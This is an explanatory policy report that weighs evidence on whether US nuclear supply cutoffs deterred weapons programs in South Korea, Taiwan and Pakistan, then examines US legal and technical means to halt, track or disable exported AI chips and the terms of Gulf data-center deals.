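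Nicholas Miller found that after 1976, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he concluded that this deterrent effect accounts for most of the decline in new programs. Nearly a dozen programs began between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

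Miller also compiled a list of cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons. According to Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book with Miller's reply, sanctions stopped an existing program in only 3 of 22 cases. Miller expected a low number, because a government that starts a program despite the threat of sanctions has usually decided to accept them. He allowed for two exceptions: governments that started before the threat was credible, as South Korea and Taiwan did, and governments that faced harsher sanctions than they had expected, as Iraq and Iran did.

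This is good evidence that dependence on the United States discouraged weapons programs, but it is weak evidence about nuclear cutoffs because Miller's measure of dependence does not single out nuclear trade. A country could buy all its reactor fuel from the United States and still score low if it received no U.S. aid and hosted no U.S. troops. South Korea would have scored high even if it had bought every reactor from Canada.

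Congress added Section 129 and the full-scope safeguards condition in 1978, so both the aid laws and the nuclear cutoff laws were in force for almost all of the period after 1976. Comparing the years before and after 1976 cannot separate their effects either.

### The laws that cut aid

The laws Miller has in mind are mainly the Symington and Glenn amendments. Senator Stuart Symington's amendment, passed in June 1976, cut off economic and military aid to countries that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology without meeting certain conditions. Senator John Glenn's 1977 amendment set a separate, stricter rule for reprocessing and made nuclear tests a ground for cutting off aid.

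Since then, a country that imports enrichment technology can keep its aid if it accepts full-scope safeguards and places the equipment under multilateral management when that is available. A country that imports reprocessing technology has no such exemption and can lose its aid even if inspectors watch the plant. The president can waive either penalty. Congress wrote nearly the same test for reprocessing into Section 129 a year later.

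Both amendments cut off American aid rather than nuclear exports such as reactor fuel, so they can hurt an aid recipient that buys no American nuclear goods but are nearly useless against a rich customer that receives no aid. A Section 129 cutoff stops nuclear exports, so it can hurt that customer but not a country that buys no American nuclear goods. The amendments also apply no matter who supplied the technology, so a country could lose American aid for buying a French plant.

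### South Korea

President Park Chung Hee started a weapons program in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea. In 1975 his government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company and presented the plant as part of its nuclear energy program.

The United States and Canada both threatened South Korea's nuclear supply. South Korea was building its first power reactor, an American one at Kori, and wanted American loans for a second. US officials tied those loans to whether South Korea went ahead with the French plant. Canada was also negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that Canada threatened to block the purchase unless South Korea gave up reprocessing.

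The United States, which had about 40,000 troops in South Korea, also threatened the alliance. In August 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger warned Park that a South Korean bomb could undermine relations with the United States. In December, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korean officials whether the plant was worth risking American reactor technology and financing, and the wider political and security partnership. Park's government canceled the plant in January 1976.

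Miller cites Daniel Drezner, who thought a nuclear cutoff would have devastated South Korea's plans for energy autonomy, and Etel Solingen, who thought the economy might have stalled without American equipment and fuel for the first reactor. Solingen's claim seems too strong for 1975, because that reactor did not begin supplying power until 1977. The threat of losing American protection was probably more frightening than the threat of a nuclear cutoff. A cutoff would have wasted money already spent and delayed future electricity, but losing protection would have exposed the country to North Korea at once, and South Vietnam had fallen only months earlier.

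The aid laws can't explain the cancellation, because Congress passed the first of them five months later. They may have helped stop the wider weapons program, which Miller says ended in the late 1970s.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began looking into nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. In 1973 it started up a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. By 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was preparing to reprocess the reactor's fuel.

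Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess spent nuclear fuel. American officials were not satisfied by the inspections that followed, and in 1977 the United States demanded much tighter limits. Taiwan shut the research reactor for a time and dismantled its reprocessing work.

Nuclear supply mattered more in Taiwan than in South Korea. Taiwan imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly oil, and planned to replace much of that oil with American-supplied reactors that ran on American enriched uranium. Miller's 2017 article describes a 1977 meeting at which most of the Taiwanese officials present said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands. They reasoned that nuclear plants would soon generate half its electricity and that the United States controlled the fuel. This is the most direct evidence in any of the three cases,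 since it gives the target government's own reasons. But Miller takes the account from a 2011 master's thesis by Alan Chang, and one meeting can't show how much the fuel supply mattered to Chiang himself.

Taiwan's security also depended on the United States, which still had a defense treaty with it and sold it weapons. American economic aid had ended in 1965, so the aid laws gave Washington relatively little to threaten. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the roundtable that Saunders and colleagues published, suggested that Taiwan might have believed the earlier American threats and carried on anyway, perhaps because it feared that the United States would abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could hide the work.

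Later events fit her suggestion. By the mid-1980s Taiwan had six American-supplied power reactors, which generated about half its electricity. Taiwan had never been more exposed to a fuel cutoff, yet its scientists secretly resumed work on extracting plutonium. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of the project. American officials then demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor permanently. Taiwan shut it down within weeks and gave up its heavy water. The United States, which had begun removing the spent fuel in the mid-1980s, took the rest.

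By 1988 the United States had no defense treaty with Taiwan and no troops on the island, so its main remaining leverage was the threat to cut off arms sales and nuclear supply. Taiwan is therefore the best evidence that the threat of a fuel cutoff can end a weapons program. But it also counts against deterrence, because Taiwan had tried again despite depending on American fuel, and the United States could use its leverage only after an informant revealed the effort.

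The removal of the spent fuel resembles the returns that Section 123 is meant to secure. But published accounts describe the United States pressing Taiwan, which depended on it, to close a Canadian-supplied reactor, rather than invoking a contractual right to take back American goods. Taiwan had also agreed to cooperate by the time the fuel was removed.

### Pakistan

Pakistan started its weapons program in January 1972. Its only power reactor, at Karachi, came from Canada and ran on natural uranium. Canada stopped supplying fuel for it in 1976, and Pakistan learned to make its own. The United States had almost no nuclear trade with Pakistan to withhold.

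The United States suspended aid to Pakistan in 1977 because Pakistan was buying a French reprocessing plant, and resumed it in 1978 after France backed out of the sale. American pressure on France had worked, but Pakistan was already building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco's program in the Netherlands. In April 1979, President Carter cut off aid again under the Symington amendment.

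The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, and Congress let him waive the Symington penalty. From 1985, aid required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a bomb. President Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped.

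Miller's dissertation cites Pakistan and Taiwan as evidence that a credible threat can stop an existing program if the country depends on the United States and did not expect sanctions. Taiwan fits that claim far better than Pakistan, where the threat lost its credibility as soon as Washington had a more urgent need. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, applied the same point to rewards, arguing that Pakistan had no reason to give up its program for American aid that it expected to get anyway.

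Pakistan's case shows that a waiver can make a threat less credible. After 1981, Pakistan's leaders had good reason to doubt American threats, and so did any other government that was watching. The case is not direct evidence about reactor fuel, but nuclear cutoff laws contain waivers too.

### Was it the alliance, the treaty or the sanctions?

The most important objection to Miller comes from Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), which argues that the United States stopped West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons in the 1960s by threatening to reduce its military protection. The Symington amendment came a decade later, so the aid laws cannot have been necessary in that case. Bell (2023) lists alliances, troop deployments, arms transfers, sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation among the tools that Washington has used to prevent proliferation. An ally usually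 faces several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one worked.

Gerzhoy's argument is consistent with Miller's main finding, because Miller counts reliance on American troops as a form of dependence. They disagree about which kind of dependence mattered. If Gerzhoy is right about allies in general, much of what Miller attributes to the sanctions laws may be the effect of American military protection.

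But *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way toward nuclear weapons despite American security guarantees. South Korea did so after American troops began to leave. A threat to remove the rest could have stopped Park, but carrying it out would have given him a stronger reason to build a bomb. A fuel cutoff makes a country poorer without making it much less safe, so in principle a president could carry it out with less fear of giving the country more reason to build a bomb.

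Another objection is that other changes in the same years make the effect of threatened cutoffs hard to isolate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and suppliers began to coordinate their export rules in the mid-1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University who also reviewed the book, worried that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might partly capture the effect of the treaty. Miller had controlled for whether each country had ratified it, and found that both ratification and dependence on the United States reduced the odds of a weapons program. But the treaty may have changed expectations even for countries outside it, and controlling for ratification would not capture that.

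Miller replied that the treaty had not been enough by itself. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, and several other countries that worried Washington were slow to ratify. He also asked why export controls would have stopped only countries close to the United States, when the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers had joined the suppliers' group too. By his count, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s.

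That is the strongest part of his case, though it depends on how researchers classify a few countries. His 2017 article counts Argentina as an American ally that pursued nuclear weapons, and Argentina began its secret enrichment project in 1978, two years after the Symington amendment. Argentina is some evidence against Miller's argument, but only if it wanted a bomb, which scholars still dispute.

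Jayita Sarkar, a historian then at Boston University, objected in the roundtable that the United States made so many exceptions that its threats had little force. She cited Pakistan and the fuel shipments that Carter approved for India. She also argued that the United States was losing economic power over its European allies and Japan in the 1970s. Miller accepted that enforcement was uneven but pointed to the programs that Washington stopped in South Korea and Taiwan. He also noted that European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, with no clear government-backed cases afterward.

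Miller largely accepted Macdonald's criticism that the book relies mainly on what governments did and contains less evidence of what they thought. He agreed that more records from the target countries would have improved it, and blamed secrecy and language barriers for the gap. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether a government stopped its weapons program because it feared losing American fuel or for reasons of its own.

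### Does selling reactors create the problem?

Another drawback of threatening cutoffs is that the United States must first help a country build a nuclear industry, which might make it easier for that country to build a bomb. In work published in 2009 and 2012, Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. He argued that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons program, so a government is more tempted to start one when it feels threatened.

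Miller replied in a 2017 article that signing an agreement is not the same as running a nuclear energy program. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller therefore counted a country as having an energy program only if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and compared such countries with all others between 1954 and 2000.

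| | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

The result depends on how an energy program is defined. If reactors under construction count, countries with energy programs look more than twice as likely to seek a bomb. But such countries are also richer and more industrialized. When Miller accounted for wealth and industry, their odds were only about 40 percent higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Having enough industry to build a bomb raised the odds of seeking one about sevenfold.

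These percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programs in the whole period, just one of them in a country with a working power reactor. One more program in such a country would have raised the first figure in the table to about 0.34 percent, above the second. Miller acknowledges that the rarity of both reactors and weapons programs limits what his tests can detect. His results are good evidence against a very large effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

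Energy programs also did not clearly help countries finish a bomb. Of the countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy program got them, compared with three of the eight without one. This comparison also depends on how North Korea is classified, which is disputed because it only briefly had power reactors under construction. If it is counted as having an energy program, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

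Miller explains the weak link by arguing that an energy program makes a country easier to watch and easier to hurt. In sixty declassified intelligence assessments, American agencies underestimated weapons programs about 15 percent of the time in countries with power reactors and about 52 percent of the time elsewhere. But their assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' programs far more often. The government also chose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may leave out some embarrassing misses.

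Among countries seeking a bomb, those with an energy program were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year as those without one. This may be partly because the United States had more to withhold from them.

Sweden is the clearest example of nuclear supply restraining a country without an open threat. In the late 1940s, its leaders planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power. But its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963, officials in the energy program had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, which meant buying American fuel and accepting American inspections. Washington had kept the price of the fuel low partly to encourage this choice. Sweden had reasons to give up the bomb besides the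 fear of losing reactor fuel, but a threat to withdraw American troops was not one of them, because Sweden had no alliance with the United States.

Japan may be similar. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons because doing so could disrupt their plans for reprocessing. But Japan also has an American security guarantee and a public strongly against the bomb. Miller uses Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan to check whether his explanation is plausible, and concedes that they are easy cases because all four were friendly to the United States.

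### How much can nuclear cutoffs take credit for?

The harder cases are the countries that lost American nuclear supply when they had little American protection to lose.

| Country | Nuclear supply at risk | Protection, arms or aid at risk | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Reactors and loans | Alliance and about 40,000 troops | Canceled the reprocessing plant |
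| Taiwan, 1976–77 | New reactors and their fuel | Defense treaty and arms sales | Stopped reprocessing work, but resumed it in the 1980s |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Fuel for six working reactors | Arms sales | Closed its research reactor |
| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Almost none | Aid, which Washington restored in 1981 | Built a bomb |
| India, 1978–82 | Fuel for Tarapur | Little | Refused full-scope safeguards |
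| South Africa, from 1975 | Fuel for Safari-1 and Koeberg | Little | Built bombs |
| Argentina, late 1970s | Fuel for research reactors | Little | Built an enrichment plant |

The threat of losing nuclear supply mattered only where the government also stood to lose American protection or arms. India, South Africa and Argentina all lost fuel supplies and continued their nuclear programs. South Africa is a complicated case because its leaders believed that the sanctions were also about apartheid and would continue even if they gave up the bomb. Miller (2019) recommends giving prompt and meaningful relief to governments that give up weapons work, and being ready to lift some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

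A cutoff can also make matters worse. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) calls for studies of such measures to weigh their unintended risks along with their successes. Argentine officials said their country built an enrichment plant because it had lost American fuel. If that is true, the plant is an example of such a risk.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well threatened cutoffs deter weapons programs, because India, Argentina and South Africa all had alternatives to American fuel. India and Argentina had designed most of their power reactors around natural uranium, and South Africa was already developing enrichment. Countries without an alternative may have decided against a weapons program before Washington had to threaten them. Sweden's history suggests that this can happen, but it is only one case, and Sweden came to depend on American supply over many years, more because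 the fuel was cheap than because of any threat.

The evidence therefore suggests that threatened nuclear cutoffs had only a modest effect on weapons programs. They were probably a secondary reason South Korea backed away from nuclear weapons and a more important reason Taiwan did, especially in 1988. They may also have kept a few other countries from starting programs. There is considerably better evidence for Miller's broader claim that dependence on the United States has deterred weapons programs since the late 1970s, but most of that dependence was on American markets, money and soldiers rather than on nuclear exports.

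## What can the United States do now to stop or take back AI chips it has exported?

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of those. A cluster is a group of AI chips, often thousands, connected in a data center so that they can work on one job.

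The United States can cut off a foreign buyer's supply of new AI chips within days. It has no general right to demand the return of chips already sold, and no publicly known way to switch them off. Since November 2026 it has also claimed some control over how foreign owners use chips they already have.

These powers come from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Chip exports don't require anything like a 123 agreement, so they are easier to stop than exports of reactor fuel, but the buyer's government usually hasn't promised anything about what happens to the chips after they are exported.

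### What each legal power reaches

| Power | Future shipments | Spare parts, software and support | Chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions | Yes | If the license covers them | Yes, as rules on use and resale |
| Suspending or revoking a license | Yes, under that license | Only what that license covers | No |
| Letter imposing a license requirement | Yes, for the goods it names | If it names them | No |
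| Entity List | Yes | Usually | No; the owner can keep using them |
| Ending validated end-user status | Yes; the buyer needs licenses again | Yes, if they need a license | No |
| Data-center rule of November 2026 | Yes | Related software and technology | Yes, if their use changes |

License conditions give the United States the most control over what happens inside a buyer's data center. BIS can limit who uses the chips, require security measures and forbid resale, as it has done with some Gulf buyers. If the buyer breaks a condition, the regulations forbid anyone who knows about the violation to service, resell or use the chips. BIS can punish people who ignore that ban, but it cannot disable the chips.

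Under 15 CFR 750.8, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, whereas a nuclear exporter is normally entitled to written reasons and a hearing first. In both systems, revoking a license has no effect on goods that have already arrived.

BIS can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a product now needs a license for certain destinations or customers. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, so competitors may first hear of it when the company warns its shareholders.

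The Entity List names foreign companies and other organizations that cannot receive American goods without a license. The license requirement usually covers everything subject to the export regulations, including replacement parts and many software updates. When BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it had to issue a temporary license so American suppliers could keep supporting existing networks and phones. That license expired in August 2020, but the equipment kept working.

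An AI cluster would probably also keep running for some time without support. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted a Meta training run on 16,384 chips 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year, and some of those would work again after a restart. An operator without spare parts could take parts from its failed machines and run a shrinking cluster for several years. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a chip mainly needs electricity, which the buyer's own country supplies.

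### The H20 letter

The Trump administration used a letter in April 2025 to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the American performance limits for China. Officials told Nvidia on April 9 that the H20 now needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, but did not have to show that any customer had broken a rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The letter did not affect H20s already in China.

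The reversal took three months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then discouraged local companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by November 2026, although it could still get licenses case by case.

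### Samsung and SK Hynix lose their status

A validated end user can receive certain American goods without a license for each shipment. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for their factories in China, which depend on American tools. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end their status on December 31. It said it would grant licenses for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expanding or upgrading them.

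The Bureau estimated that this would mean about a thousand extra license applications a year. Shortly before the deadline, press reports said that officials had instead approved both companies' tool imports for all of 2026. The companies kept their supply but now depended on a yearly decision, as Euratom had from 1980 to 1995.

The United States did not ask for the tools back. But chip factories constantly need replacement parts, so controlling new deliveries also gave it considerable influence over the tools already installed. It would have less influence over a data center, which can run for years without new deliveries.

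BIS created a similar status for data centers in 2024 so that approved operators could import AI chips without separate licenses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS abolished the program in November 2026. Foreign data centers that need licenses can no longer use it to avoid applying for them.

### The rules since November 2026

The current rules took effect on November 19, 2026. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters previously needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operated. The current rules add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports.

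The larger change restricts rented computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the full computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

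The rule also applies to lawfully exported chips that are already running. A change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule binds whoever holds the chips, including an owner who took no part in the original sale.

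Suppose a company in Norvia, the imaginary country used earlier, lawfully bought 5,000 H100s and rents them to local banks. In 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, which requires an American license. If it goes ahead without one, the United States can fine it, put it on the Entity List and forbid Nvidia to service the chips involved. But the chips stay in Norvia, and the Chinese company can keep using them until the owner cuts it off.

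Data centers that already serve such customers on a significant scale must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is therefore to withhold future chips. An operator planning to expand would take that threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

The legal basis for this part of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote computing, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. The firm also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

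Because BIS clearly can attach conditions to exports, its argument is stronger for new chips that have not yet shipped than for machines that a foreign company has owned for years and rents out. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data center's computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive ban that will surprise companies that thought such rentals were legal.

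### Is there any right to have chips returned?

The Export Administration Regulations have no equivalent of the right of return in Section 123. A foreign company that buys a chip owns it. The regulations restrict what the company may do with the chip, but they do not give the United States a claim to it.

Two narrower provisions can require goods to be returned. Under 15 CFR 758.8, officials who suspect a violation can order whoever controls a shipment to send it back or unload it at a port, where it stays under bond. This rule is meant for cargo on its way to a buyer. The other provision lets companies take some goods abroad without a license, usually for up to a year, and then requires them to bring the goods home. It works because the company still controls the goods.

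BIS could probably write a return requirement into a license, for example by making the seller keep a right to buy the chips back if the customer broke its conditions. No published rule requires this. Individual licenses are confidential, so we can't rule out that one contains such a term.

Returning AI chips would be much easier than returning spent fuel, because chips aren't radioactive and ordinary trucks and aircraft can carry them. But as with nuclear fuel, the owner's government would have to enforce a U.S. demand for their return through its own courts or police.

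Much of this problem disappears if a US cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, owns the chips in a foreign data center. Its customers have only accounts, which the company can close from the United States. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. The US government can similarly use sanctions to forbid an American company to serve a particular customer.

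An American company that owns AI chips abroad can be sure of stopping its customers' access only while it controls the building that houses them. A hostile host government could seize the machines or order local staff to keep them running. The company could still lock its accounts and withdraw its software, so the government would have to rebuild much of the system before it could use the chips.

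### Finding the chips

Before officials could recall or disable a smuggled chip, they would have to know it was missing. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted on December 3 that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China. He said it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where chips end up, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, after some inspections of shipments were blocked, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

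Location verification could make this easier. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

For example, a server in Singapore could check the location of a chip licensed for Malaysia. A reply within 8 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,200 kilometers away. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

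The smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia respond in its place, or could keep the chip off the internet. If the chip were offline, BIS would learn that it had stopped responding, but not where it was. An honest customer might also have unplugged a chip for repairs, so inspectors would still have to visit.

Nvidia already offers a partial version of this system, its free Fleet Intelligence software, which reads data from servers and helps customers show what chips they have and where. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays as part of the evidence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence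 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The software was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and it works only if the customer installs it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement. Nvidia has also not announced a penalty for customers who refuse. Location checks are in commercial use with cooperative customers, but nobody has shown publicly that they work at scale against determined smugglers.

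### What Congress may require

In March 2026, a House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (bill text quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

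The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept regular inspections or written statements from companies. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler can sign a false statement or prepare for an inspection announced in advance. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. She is right that surprise matters, and IAEA inspectors make some visits at short notice.

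In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, though its decision two weeks later to require tracking software abroad makes it easier to believe.

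The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees to enforce the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The CBO also expects BIS to deny more export licenses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, instead expects that BIS could safely approve more exports if it could check where chips were.

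By November 2026 the Senate's annual defense bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to chips abroad. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include all three in the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

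The Chip Security Act does not require an off switch, since a mechanism that only verifies a chip's location would satisfy it. However, the version introduced in May 2025 ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

### Could anyone switch a chip off?

Manufacturers already have some of the technology needed to limit chips after export. An Nvidia chip runs only firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) that Nvidia has signed with a secret key. This keeps intruders from replacing the firmware, but it also means Nvidia could write firmware that limits the chip and that nobody else could easily alter.

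Nvidia has limited its own products before. In 2021 it used hardware checks, firmware and driver software to slow mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum on some gaming GPUs. It then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outside programmers had defeated the limit on others. A foreign government trying to remove limits on a large AI cluster would have more money and skill than those programmers.

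A new firmware limit would also have to be installed on the chip to take effect. Data center owners normally decide when to install updates, and an owner who expected to be cut off could keep the old version. Disabling chips remotely would work much better if they needed regular permission to keep running.

Nvidia sells some of its data-center software by subscription, and a feature may slow down or stop when the license runs out. But customers can usually run AI models without that software. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation described a stronger version, which they called offline licensing, in which the chip itself would stop or slow down after a certain amount of work unless the owner entered a new code. The mechanism would not need an internet connection, so taking the chip offline would not get around the limit.

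BIS could use its ordinary export powers to stop such a chip from working. In December 2024 it clarified that its rules cover software keys, including keys that renew permission to use hardware, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted. If a chip needed a new key every three months, BIS could refuse to license the next one. This would be the closest equivalent to withholding reactor fuel, because the chips would run until their current key expired and then stop. No company is known to sell a major AI chip that works this way.

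Nvidia has publicly refused to build a kill switch into its chips. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had security "backdoors". The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had claimed tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such feature, and nobody has published evidence that it does.

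Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He contrasted this with optional software that the user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it was optional. It fits less well now that Nvidia plans to require it abroad, although it only reads data and cannot stop a chip.

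The security objection is strongest against a switch that anyone with the right key could operate over the internet. Whoever stole the key could disable chips in hospitals, banks and laboratories in many countries at once, including the United States if the same chips were sold there. Nvidia has already suffered a similar theft. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that it used to sign software, and criminals then used them to make malware look genuine.

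The objection is weaker against offline licensing, because the chips accept no shutdown command for an attacker to send. Stolen keys would more likely let owners evade the limit. The main danger is that an attack, a technical fault or a political dispute could interrupt the issuing of new codes, which would eventually stop law-abiding customers from using their chips too. Longer permissions would reduce that danger but would also give an owner more time to use the chips after the United States had cut it off.

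Either design would have to be built into the chip before it was sold. Chips already installed without one run without a permission that could expire, so a law requiring off switches starting in 2027 would not affect chips exported before then.

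## What do the Gulf data-center deals say about compliance and termination?

The Gulf deals set rules for companies that hold American AI chips, but no published term lets the United States take installed chips back or switch them off. The only consequences the deals state are that Microsoft can seek financial penalties from the Emirati AI company G42 through arbitration, and that G42's permission to import chips without a license runs out in April 2027.

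The deals have up to three layers. In a framework, two governments agree on broad goals, such as how many chips a country may buy. An export license lets a company ship particular chips, on conditions that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can enforce. In contracts, companies agree on who owns and runs the machines. If G42 broke a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft could make a claim against it. BIS could punish G42 only if the conduct also violated a license or a regulation, but it could refuse future licenses either way.

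### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. American officials worried about the company's past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, so Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, though both governments helped shape it.

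Nobody has released the text of the agreement between Microsoft and G42, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reconstructs its main terms from company statements and press reports. Both companies promise to obey American export law and to keep the technology from being diverted. G42 must check who its customers are and exclude Chinese ones. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the rest of the data center.

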